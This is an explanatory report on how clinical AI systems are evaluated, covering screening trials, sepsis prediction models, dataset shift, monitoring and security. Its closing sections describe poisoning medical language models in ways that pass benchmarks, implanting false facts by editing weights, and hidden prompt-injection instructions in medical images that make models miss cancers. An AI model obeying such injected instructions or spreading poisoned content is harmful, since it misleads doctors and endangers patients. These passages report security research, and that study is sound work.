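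The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two non-randomised comparisons in which AI-supported reading found 17% and 18% more cancers. In one, false positives also fell by 32%. These results are hard to interpret because the women, radiologists or equipment may have differed between the groups. A randomised trial has since confirmed the increase in detection, but not the fall in false positives.

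Randomisation does not help if the investigators measure the wrong outcome. Sánchez reports a trial with 685 patients that tested software for marking suspicious spots during a colonoscopy. The software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional adenomas were small, and the trial did not measure how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer, so the benefit to patients is uncertain. An accurate system may also fail to change what staff do, as in a Copenhagen trial of software that monitored emergency calls.

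### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) is the largest randomised trial of this kind of software so far. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the investigators assigned 105,934 women in the Swedish screening programme to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, software first scored each mammogram. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

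Sánchez summarises the results, which the investigators published in stages. In the first 80,033 women, the AI-supported procedure detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the full trial, the detection rates were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, a statistically significant increase of 29%, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

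Detecting more cancers could simply mean that the software finds harmless ones. The investigators had therefore chosen the rate of interval cancers as the main outcome, which took two years of follow-up to measure. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

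The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new procedure is not worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to stay below 1.20, which it narrowly did. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" and a fall of 12%. This is correct as a count (82 women against 93), but chance could easily explain a difference of 11. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel also describes the reduction as non-significant. Gommers and colleagues report fewer invasive, large and aggressive interval cancers in the AI group, but without a statistical test.

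Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In screening, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the sum of those cancers and the interval cancers. Using the trial's rates, this is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) for the AI group. If the interval cancer rate had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%, so roughly two thirds of the gain comes from the additional cancers found at screening. The value of that part of the gain depends on whether those cancers would ever have harmed the women.

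The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel thinks the additional cancers found with the software would have caused symptoms, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. This is plausible, but some small invasive cancers grow too slowly to cause symptoms in a woman's lifetime. As Sánchez points out, none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Later screening rounds could provide some evidence, because they should find fewer dangerous cancers if the software is merely finding them earlier.

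At least one radiologist read every mammogram in the MASAI trial, so the result doesn't support letting software clear women on its own. The trial used version 1.7 of a product called Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared this version with version 2.1 on stored Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). It would send more of the cancers to two radiologists, which is probably an advantage, but nobody has tested it in a trial like MASAI. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

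### The published evidence for products on the market

Few products have been through anything comparable. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for peer-reviewed studies of the 173 CE-marked AI products for radiology listed in a public register in March 2023. They found at least one study for 66% of the products. In the previous count, published in 2021, van Leeuwen and colleagues found at least one for 36 of 100 products.

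Part of the increase came from products that had been on sale for longer. Among the 85 products in both counts, the share with published evidence rose from 39% to 81%. A product needed only one paper to count, whatever the paper's quality or result, so Antonissen and colleagues also sorted the studies by what they measured. For 35% of the products, the best available study covered only technical performance or the software's accuracy on its own. For 31%, at least one study measured effects on radiologists' diagnoses, treatment, patients' health or costs, up from 18% in the earlier count. For some of these products, the only such evidence was a reader study, in which no patient's care changed.

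The studies became more rigorous in only some respects. A larger share of the newer ones used data from several centres (41%, up from 30%), but only 16% were prospective and 45% were independent of the manufacturer. Both of these shares were slightly lower than before, though the declines could be due to chance.

A product without published studies may still have been tested. Manufacturers must provide clinical evidence to obtain a CE mark under the MDR, but hospitals generally cannot see that evidence. The count is also more than three years old and ends before the first MASAI results.

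*Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* updated Antonissen and colleagues' collection with studies published up to January 2025. Of 16 CE-marked products that look for lung cancer on CT scans, six (38%) had no peer-reviewed evidence, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The share for radiology as a whole was similar two years earlier, at 34%.

### Language models and the people who use them

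A radiologist using image-reading software usually sees the same image as the software. A language model depends on what the user types, and the user must then interpret a free-text answer. Testing the model alone leaves out both steps.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website.

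On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of the scenarios and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as these users, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message was incomplete. Many users then failed to pick the right suggestion. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which about a third were correct. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency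 care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Under the Guidelines, this is a failure of reliability as well as accuracy.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the problem. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Patients simulated by another language model did better than real people, and their results for naming conditions were unrelated to those of the human participants.

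The study's participants were not ill, and they may have made less effort than someone worried about a real headache. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The data are from August to October 2024, and the models are now outdated. Newer models would probably do better alone, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using them would too.

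Later studies have moved closer to clinical practice. In one, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons defined in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six (Live Well News, *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients*, 2026). With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Google's parent company funded the study, which had no comparison group.

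Doctors have had some of the same difficulties as lay users. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases and doctors without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had more encouraging results with a system that cites its sources. Forty-six dermatology physicians answered exam questions, then could change their answers after seeing the system's answers and citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study had no control group that reconsidered the questions without the system, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

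The citations gave an informal indication of how likely an error was. When most of the physicians who rated a question thought that at least one citation supported the system's answer, the answer was correct 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. But citations could also mislead physicians. In cases where the physician was initially right and the system was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support the system's answer, and in 2 of 25 when none did. These numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to take seriously.

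The most demanding of the 2026 studies, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without advice from GPT-4o in the electronic record. The study enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back or an unplanned transfer to hospital. The failure rate was 2.2% with the model and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were very unevenly spread across the clinics.

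Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert and rated 92% of its outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The diagnoses and treatment plans in their notes improved, but any effect on patients was too small for the trial to detect. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, and by the time such a trial ended, the clinics would probably be using a different model.

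## Will the system still work in another hospital, or a year later?

A clinical AI system's accuracy is measured on a particular group of patients, at certain hospitals, over a limited period. Whether that accuracy holds elsewhere is a question of reliability. The Guidelines distinguish reliability from reproducibility, which means that the system behaves the same way under the same conditions.

### Repeating a test and varying it

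Most image-reading and risk-prediction systems don't change after training and always calculate the same score from the same data, so evaluators learn little from running them twice on the same X-ray. Evaluators have to test them on different patients, with different equipment or in another hospital.

Language models usually choose each word partly at random. Suppose a model recommends urgent referral for a suspicious mole in 97 of 100 runs, whatever the hospital or the patient's age. Most doctors would call that reliable, but it is not strictly reproducible, and three patients in 100 get different advice for no medical reason.

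Reproducibility also helps evaluators investigate reliability. If false alarms double after a hospital buys a new scanner, an engineer can run images from before and after the purchase through the same software version and compare the scores. If the software gives different answers to identical images, the engineer needs many repeat runs to separate the scanner's effect from chance.

### Why performance changes

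Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. It has several causes, which often occur together.

Patients differ between hospitals. A model developed on people with advanced pneumonia may miss early cases, which show up more faintly on an X-ray. A sepsis warning system from the US software company Epic did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One likely reason is that a fast pulse or an abnormal blood count has many possible causes in someone who is already seriously ill, so it is weaker evidence of infection.

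Equipment and record systems differ too. Scanners from two manufacturers produce images with different contrast and noise, and two laboratories may measure the same substance by different methods. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of what happened to clinical AI systems after development. Among these, Rohren and colleagues (2025) linked variation in false alarms to the make of the scanner, and Subasri and colleagues (2025) traced harmful shifts to hospital type, admission route, patient age and changes in laboratory tests.

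A third cause is the shortcut, in which a model learns something that accompanies the disease in the training data instead of the disease itself. Suppose developers combine X-rays from a hospital where pneumonia is common with X-rays from one where it is rare, and the two hospitals use different styles of lettering to mark the patient's left and right side. Training rewards any pattern that reduces errors, so the model learns to associate one style of lettering with a higher risk. It scores well on test images from the same two hospitals because they contain the same link. At a third hospital, the lettering carries no information about pneumonia, so the model is less accurate.

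Finally, a system can get worse over time in the same hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* points out that a model's behaviour can change even if nobody modifies it, because patients, treatments, devices and coding systems change. Sometimes only the inputs change, for example when a clinic begins to see older patients. In other cases, the relation between inputs and outcome changes (concept drift), for example when a new treatment makes a high-risk condition less dangerous.

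The AUROC may not reveal such a change, because a model can keep ranking patients correctly while its calibration worsens, which seems to be the usual pattern. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), which brings together 25 reviews, cites a systematic review by Guo and colleagues (2021) that found calibration deteriorated over time more often than the ability to tell ill and healthy people apart.

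### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

The best-known demonstration of a shortcut in medical imaging is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and tested each network on new patients from the same source and on patients from elsewhere.

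| Training data | AUROC at the same source | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 at Mount Sinai, 0.725 in Indiana |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 at NIH, 0.756 in Indiana |
| NIH and Mount Sinai | 0.931 | 0.815 in Indiana |

The networks performed worse elsewhere in all five comparisons, and significantly so in three. The other two comparisons used data from Indiana that included only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a substantial drop in performance.

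The figure of 0.931 is not good evidence for training on data from several hospitals. When Zech and colleagues tested the jointly trained network at each hospital separately, its AUROC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It did better on the combined images because it could tell the hospitals apart, and pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images.

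The AUROC compares random pairs of one ill and one healthy person, which makes it possible to estimate how much this helps. In the full data, about 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from NIH, so in roughly 73% of pairs the ill person was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at NIH. A program that ignores the lungs and scores patients only by source, with Mount Sinai higher, gets all these pairs right. It ties on another 25%, where both people come from the same source. Ties count half, so its AUROC is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a program on their test images and obtained 0.861.

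A network trained to recognise where an image came from was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. Networks could also identify the hospital department, which matters because some departments have sicker patients than others.

In a further experiment, Zech and colleagues built training sets with 10,000 patients from each source and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When 5% of patients at each source had pneumonia, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test data. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one source as at the other, the network's score on its own test data rose, but its score in Indiana did not. This is stronger evidence for the shortcut than the first comparison, in which the hospitals differed in many ways.

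The study had no analysis plan set in advance, and its three sources established the correct answers differently. Curators labelled the Indiana images by hand from the radiologists' reports, while software extracted the labels from the reports at the other two. Some of the drop could therefore come from inconsistent labels. The network is also dated. But the arithmetic of the combined AUROC applies to any model, so a buyer should ask for separate results from each hospital whenever a manufacturer reports one figure for several hospitals.

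### What researchers mean by "robust"

A system may have to withstand other changes besides a move to a new hospital. *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 publications that used the term "robustness" and found eight meanings.

| Robust to | Example | Stage at which it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs | Blur, noise or a change of brightness in an image | Data collection |
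| Missing data | Nobody ordered one of the blood tests | Data collection |
| Label noise | Experts disagree about the diagnoses used for training | Data collection |
| Imbalanced data | Only 11% of the patients in the data died | Data collection |
| Choice of features | A measurement taken from an ultrasound image depends on the contrast setting | Development |
| Choice and training of the model | Slightly different training settings give a different model | Development |
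| External data and domain shift | Another hospital, scanner or age group | Validation and use |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone alters an image to change the result | Validation and use |

A manufacturer that calls its product robust may therefore have tested any of these. Altered inputs, missing data and external data correspond most closely to reliability in the Guidelines, while adversarial attacks belong to security. None of the eight covers reproducibility in the sense of repeated runs of a finished system, although the sixth comes close because it concerns what happens when developers retrain the model.

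Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical field, data, model and type of robustness. Altered inputs were the most common type, with 142 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data the least common, with 15 (3%). Researchers working with images often studied label noise and attacks, while missing data came up mainly in research on patient records. Researchers tended to study the problems typical of their own data, so even a long list of robustness tests for a product that reads scans may not cover incomplete records.

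The count probably overstates the share of noise tests, because the search terms included "noise" and "perturbation" but not "reliability" or "stability". Altered inputs are understandably popular, since a researcher can blur existing images in an afternoon, while obtaining images from another hospital may take months of negotiation. But testing with altered inputs can't replace testing on another hospital's images, because a network that recognises hospitals by their lettering could perform well on blurred images and still fail at the next hospital.

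### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The software recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes from data in the electronic record and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold.

In 2021, researchers led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, using their hospital's records from December 2018 to October 2019. According to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, sepsis occurred in 2,552 of 38,455 hospital stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Roughly 6,900 stays therefore had an alert, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so about seven out of eight were false alarms.

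The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the researchers as calling this "substantially worse" than the performance Epic had reported. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* notes that the model was also poorly calibrated.

Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered the billing codes it relied on too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins. The timing matters because a late alert still counts as a success if the evaluator checks only whether the patient had sepsis at some point.

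The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise because of the doctor's suspicion rather than the patient's condition. This works like the shortcut in the X-ray study. It improves the results on stored records, but on the ward doctors get alerts about infections they already suspect.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) report in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that external validations of the first version produced AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Michigan was therefore not simply an unlucky choice of hospital, and a hospital could not have predicted its own result from any one of these figures.

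### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different technique, based on many small decision trees, and a hospital can have it fine-tuned on data from its own past patients. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far, covering 227,091 visits to four US health systems. It uses data collected after each system had started using its own fine-tuned version of the model. To make the results comparable, the study used the threshold at which each version caught 60% of sepsis cases.

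| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version did better than the first everywhere. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 and positive predictive values between 7% and 14%. Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for the second version at three hospitals, and this time the independent results were similar to Epic's.

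The differences between the health systems remained large. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. Michigan and Oregon, where the results were weaker, contributed only specialist referral centres, with sicker patients and longer stays.

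The last row of the table concerns Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, because those scores are too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. If these patients counted as missed, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%, and about 54% of Emory's. An alert could not have given them much warning in any case, but a hospital that expects the software to cover everyone who arrives with sepsis should know about the gap. Its size depends partly on how quickly the hospital's laboratory works.

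These figures all count a whole visit as one case, but nurses and doctors receive individual alerts, sometimes several about the same patient. When Wong and colleagues assessed each score separately, staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

Tuttle and colleagues examined this difference at three hospitals near Boston, where the second version was running silently and without local fine-tuning. Across 31,951 hospital stays, the AUROC was 0.86 when measured by stay, with six false alerts for every true one. When measured by individual prediction, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

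They argue that the usual analysis by stay makes the model look better than it is. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the hours before onset and discards earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Analysis by prediction is also problematic, because the result depends on how far ahead the evaluator looks.

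The AUROC of 0.62 is also well below the 0.75 to 0.85 that Wong and colleagues found for individual predictions. The lack of fine-tuning may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated performance separately for each hour after admission and then averaged it, which leaves out any gain in AUROC from sepsis being most common early in a stay. In the X-ray study, mixing hospitals with different rates of pneumonia raised the AUROC, and mixing hours with different rates of sepsis can do the same.

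The two studies also lead to different conclusions about a popular remedy for too many alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting further alerts for a patient after one goes off, and found that doing so for eight hours greatly reduced the total. Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule and saw the AUROC fall to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think an early false alarm often mutes the later, correct one. A hospital should test its muting rule along with the model, because the rule determines which predictions reach the staff.

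Neither study measured whether the alerts improved patients' health. Wong and colleagues also had to rely on a definition of sepsis that requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. If alerts prompt such orders, some patients will meet the definition because of the alert, and the model's predictions for them will be counted as correct. The rate of sepsis did not change after the hospitals switched versions, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

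### Language models

The input to a language model can vary in ways that a scan cannot. Two patients with the same illness describe it differently, and the same description may produce a different answer each time. Two participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment received opposite advice about a brain haemorrhage, which may have been due to their wording, what each had written before, or chance. To find out which, an evaluator would have to send each message many times and compare the answers.

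To test how wording affects a model's advice, the evaluator first changes details that should not matter, such as spelling, word order or the patient's name, and checks that the advice stays the same. The evaluator then changes a detail that should matter, for example by adding that the patient takes a blood thinner, and checks that the advice changes. The second check is needed because a model that told everyone to see a doctor today would always pass the first.

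A test of repeatability asks a model the same questions several times. Suppose that a model is right in 90% of its answers to a set of questions with two possible answers. Two different systems could have this average, and asking each question only once would not distinguish them. The first is always right on 90% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The second has a 90% chance of being right each time it answers any question, independently of its other answers, so two runs contradict each other in 18% of cases, and only 35% of questions get ten correct answers in a row. The second system is less reproducible but easier to improve, because the majority answer from five runs is right 99% of the time, while repeating the questions does not make the first system more accurate.

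Developers can also reduce randomness by making the model select the most probable word each time. Answers to the same question then vary less, but they can still differ because small differences in computation can change which of two almost equally probable words ranks first. The model may also still change its advice when a patient rephrases the question, and it will repeat its mistakes more consistently.

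Researchers were late to study the robustness of these systems in healthcare. Only one of the publications that Balendran and colleagues reviewed tested attacks on clinical notes. In that study, Wang and colleagues (2019) substituted medical terms, replaced words and removed adverbs. When Balendran and colleagues searched again in October 2024 for work on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, they found only two eligible studies.

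El Arab and colleagues describe two more recent tests in their review of 18 studies, neither in routine care. In one, a model that wrote out its reasoning about radiology cases sometimes reasoned correctly but gave the wrong conclusion. An evaluator who compares repeated answers therefore has to check the conclusions as well as whether the explanations agree. In the other test, a language model made readers of brain scans faster and more accurate on average, but led them to change some correct decisions to incorrect ones.

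A benefit measured in one setting may also not appear in the next. The review of reviews by El Arab and colleagues includes a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models. Some of its average results favoured the combination of clinician and model, but the prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new setting, included the possibility of no benefit.

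### Testing before use

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to turn general principles into advice for medicine. Over two years, 117 experts from 50 countries developed the guideline, which makes 30 recommendations under six principles. Two of these principles together cover what the EU Guidelines call reliability. Universality covers whether a tool generalises to other settings and works with the systems used there. Robustness covers reliability, resilience, safety and security.

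The experts disagreed about whether to recommend clinical evaluation at several centres or at the hospital that will use the tool. The sepsis results suggest that a hospital needs both. Testing at several centres shows how much performance varies and in which kinds of hospital the tool performs poorly. But a particular hospital cannot choose its threshold from those tests, since the four health systems needed thresholds from 14 to 37.

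Lekadir and colleagues also replaced a recommendation to train on "diverse, heterogeneous data" with one to use representative data. Images from ten university hospitals in ten countries are diverse, but they do not represent the patients of a small district hospital. The guideline sets higher standards for tools for use on patients than for research prototypes. In an early round, however, Lekadir and colleagues dropped recommendations that drew strong objections, mostly those that prescribed particular methods. The medical guideline therefore leaves its users some of the same choices as the general one does.

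External validation should report results for patient groups as well as for hospitals. At the Boston hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the younger patients without sepsis, but about 32% of the older ones. The overall AUROC of 0.86 overstated the model's performance in the older group, which had more than half of all sepsis cases.

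Buyers often cannot find such figures in public documents. In a review of 692 summaries that the US Food and Drug Administration published for approved AI devices, 81.6% gave no information on patients' ages and only 3.6% reported race or ethnicity, according to El Arab and colleagues' review of reviews. A device without these figures may still work well for all groups, but a hospital with many elderly patients would have to check for itself that the device works for them.

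A hospital can check this with a silent trial on its own patients. Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), cited by El Arab and colleagues, reviewed 75 such trials and found that performance often declined between the retrospective test and the silent trial. The trials varied widely in method, and many focused on technical measures with little checking by clinicians.

A small hospital that tests the system locally may see too few cases to measure its sensitivity precisely. If the hospital has 20 cases of sepsis during a two-month trial and the system catches 12, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from under 40% to about 80%. Hospitals with similar patients and equipment could pool their results, as long as they also report each hospital's results separately.

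### Monitoring and updates

Once a system is in use, its owners can monitor its inputs, its outputs and patients' outcomes. Inputs, such as patients' ages, image quality and the share of missing values, are available immediately and can reveal a new scanner or a broken connection. Outputs, such as the number of alerts per day, are nearly as quick to check. Only outcomes show whether the predictions were right, and they may not be known for days in the case of sepsis or years in the case of cancer.

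No single kind of monitoring is enough. El Arab and colleagues reviewed 18 studies, including one in which Kore and colleagues (2024) found clinically meaningful changes in the data without an obvious drop in overall performance. In another, Schinkel and colleagues (2023) found that a model's performance stayed stable although the clinical context was changing. A hospital that monitors only inputs could therefore repair a model that still works, while one that monitors only overall performance could miss a problem in a small group of patients.

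Random variation makes a real decline in performance hard to spot. Suppose a hospital has 50 sepsis cases a month and its system catches 60% of them. Chance alone will move the number it catches each month between about 23 and 37. If the true sensitivity fell to 50%, the system would catch 25 cases in an average month, which could look like chance. Staff would need several months of results to be reasonably sure. They should agree in advance what result will trigger an investigation, or they may explain away one bad month after another.

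Few hospitals have shown how to monitor clinical AI well. El Arab and colleagues' review of reviews cites Andersen and colleagues (2024), who found 39 publications on the subject. Only nine described methods that had been tested or used in a clinic. Three dealt with fairness between patient groups, and only one of those described a method in use. Andersen and colleagues also found very little official guidance on which measures to track or what level should prompt action. El Arab and colleagues warn that the reviews they cover draw partly on the same sources, so frequent calls for monitoring are not evidence that it works.

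Retraining a model whose performance has deteriorated can also do harm. One danger is the feedback loop behind ALTAI's question about invalidated training data, in which a warning that helps prevent the predicted event later looks like a false alarm. Kim and colleagues (2025), another of the 18 studies, showed that monitoring that accounts for this effect can avoid harmful retraining. Fine-tuning a model at one hospital can also make it perform worse elsewhere, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

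Every update therefore needs a new evaluation, even if the average accuracy has not changed. If two versions of a yes-or-no test are each right in 90% of cases but are never wrong about the same patient, they disagree on 20% of patients. Staff who have learned where the old version goes wrong will not expect the new errors. Evaluators can run both versions on the same cases and examine those that only the old version got right. Wong and colleagues did part of this for the sepsis model by keeping the first version running silently after the second replaced it, which let them compare the two on the same patients.

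Because of fine-tuning, each of the four health systems was in effect using its own model, so good results at one do not validate the version at another. A hospital that fine-tunes the model again has a version that nobody has tested. If a language model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may be the one to change it. A hospital can prepare by asking for fixed versions and advance notice of changes, and by keeping a private set of test cases to run several times each before it accepts a new version.

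## What happens when the system is attacked or fails?

Good evaluation makes failures rarer, but a hospital still has to plan for them. The main question on fallback plans in the 2019 assessment list covers attacks and other unexpected situations together. This makes sense on a ward, because if the sepsis alarms stop, patients are in the same danger and nurses need the same backup whether the cause is an attack or a broken cable.

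### Types of attack

In medicine, the types of attack that the Guidelines mention could look like this:

- Data poisoning: an attacker plants false examples in the training data. Someone might add photographs of melanomas, labelled as harmless moles, to a public image collection. A tool that learns from the collection would then overlook similar cancers.
- Adversarial inputs: an attacker alters an input so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the model gives a different result. A clinic that earns money from eye injections might alter photographs of the retina so that the software reports a disease the patient does not have.
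- Model leakage: outsiders obtain the model or information it contains. A language model trained on doctors' letters might reveal details of a real patient's illness to a stranger.
- Attacks on infrastructure: an attacker disables the computers, networks or storage that the system needs. Ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, might block a hospital's image archive and leave its X-ray software with nothing to read.

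Some of these failures also occur without an attacker, for example when a new scanner changes the images.

Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack the Guidelines do not mention. These models receive their instructions and the material they process through the same channel, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a referral letter or a scan contains a hidden instruction, the model may follow it, and a doctor who asked for a summary of the letter would then get the summary the attacker wanted.

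### Poisoned models that pass their tests

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular collection of text for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors, yet scored as well as models trained on the original text on the benchmarks that developers routinely use for medical language models.

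An attacker may also tamper with a finished model. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), researchers implanted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. They tested the attack on 1,025 such facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

Good test results are weak evidence of security, because a benchmark contains a limited set of questions and an attacker can avoid detection by corrupting only the model's answers to other questions. A hospital can ask where the training data came from and who has had access to the model since training, but few suppliers of general-purpose models could fully say where their data came from.

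The alternative is to check the model's answers. Alber and colleagues compared them with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. Together these figures imply that about one warning in five was a false alarm. A larger share of warnings would be false in routine use, where harmful answers should be much rarer than in the experiment.

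### Hidden instructions in medical images

*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four general-purpose models that can interpret images. The images came from 18 patients with confirmed cancer and included scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. The models missed 17% to 41% of the lesions without an attack, and 57% to 92% with hidden instructions to ignore the cancer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest miss rate in both conditions, while GPT-4o's rose from 22% to 89%.

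The attackers needed access only to material the model would read, not to the model, and people would not easily notice some of the instructions in that material. Two defences had limited success. Telling the model to answer ethically cut the share of successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but did not protect the other three models. A second copy of the same model, meant to look for malicious content and correct the first one's answer, did not protect them either.

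Every image in the study showed cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms. Even without an attack, the models were unfit for diagnosis because the best of them missed one lesion in six.

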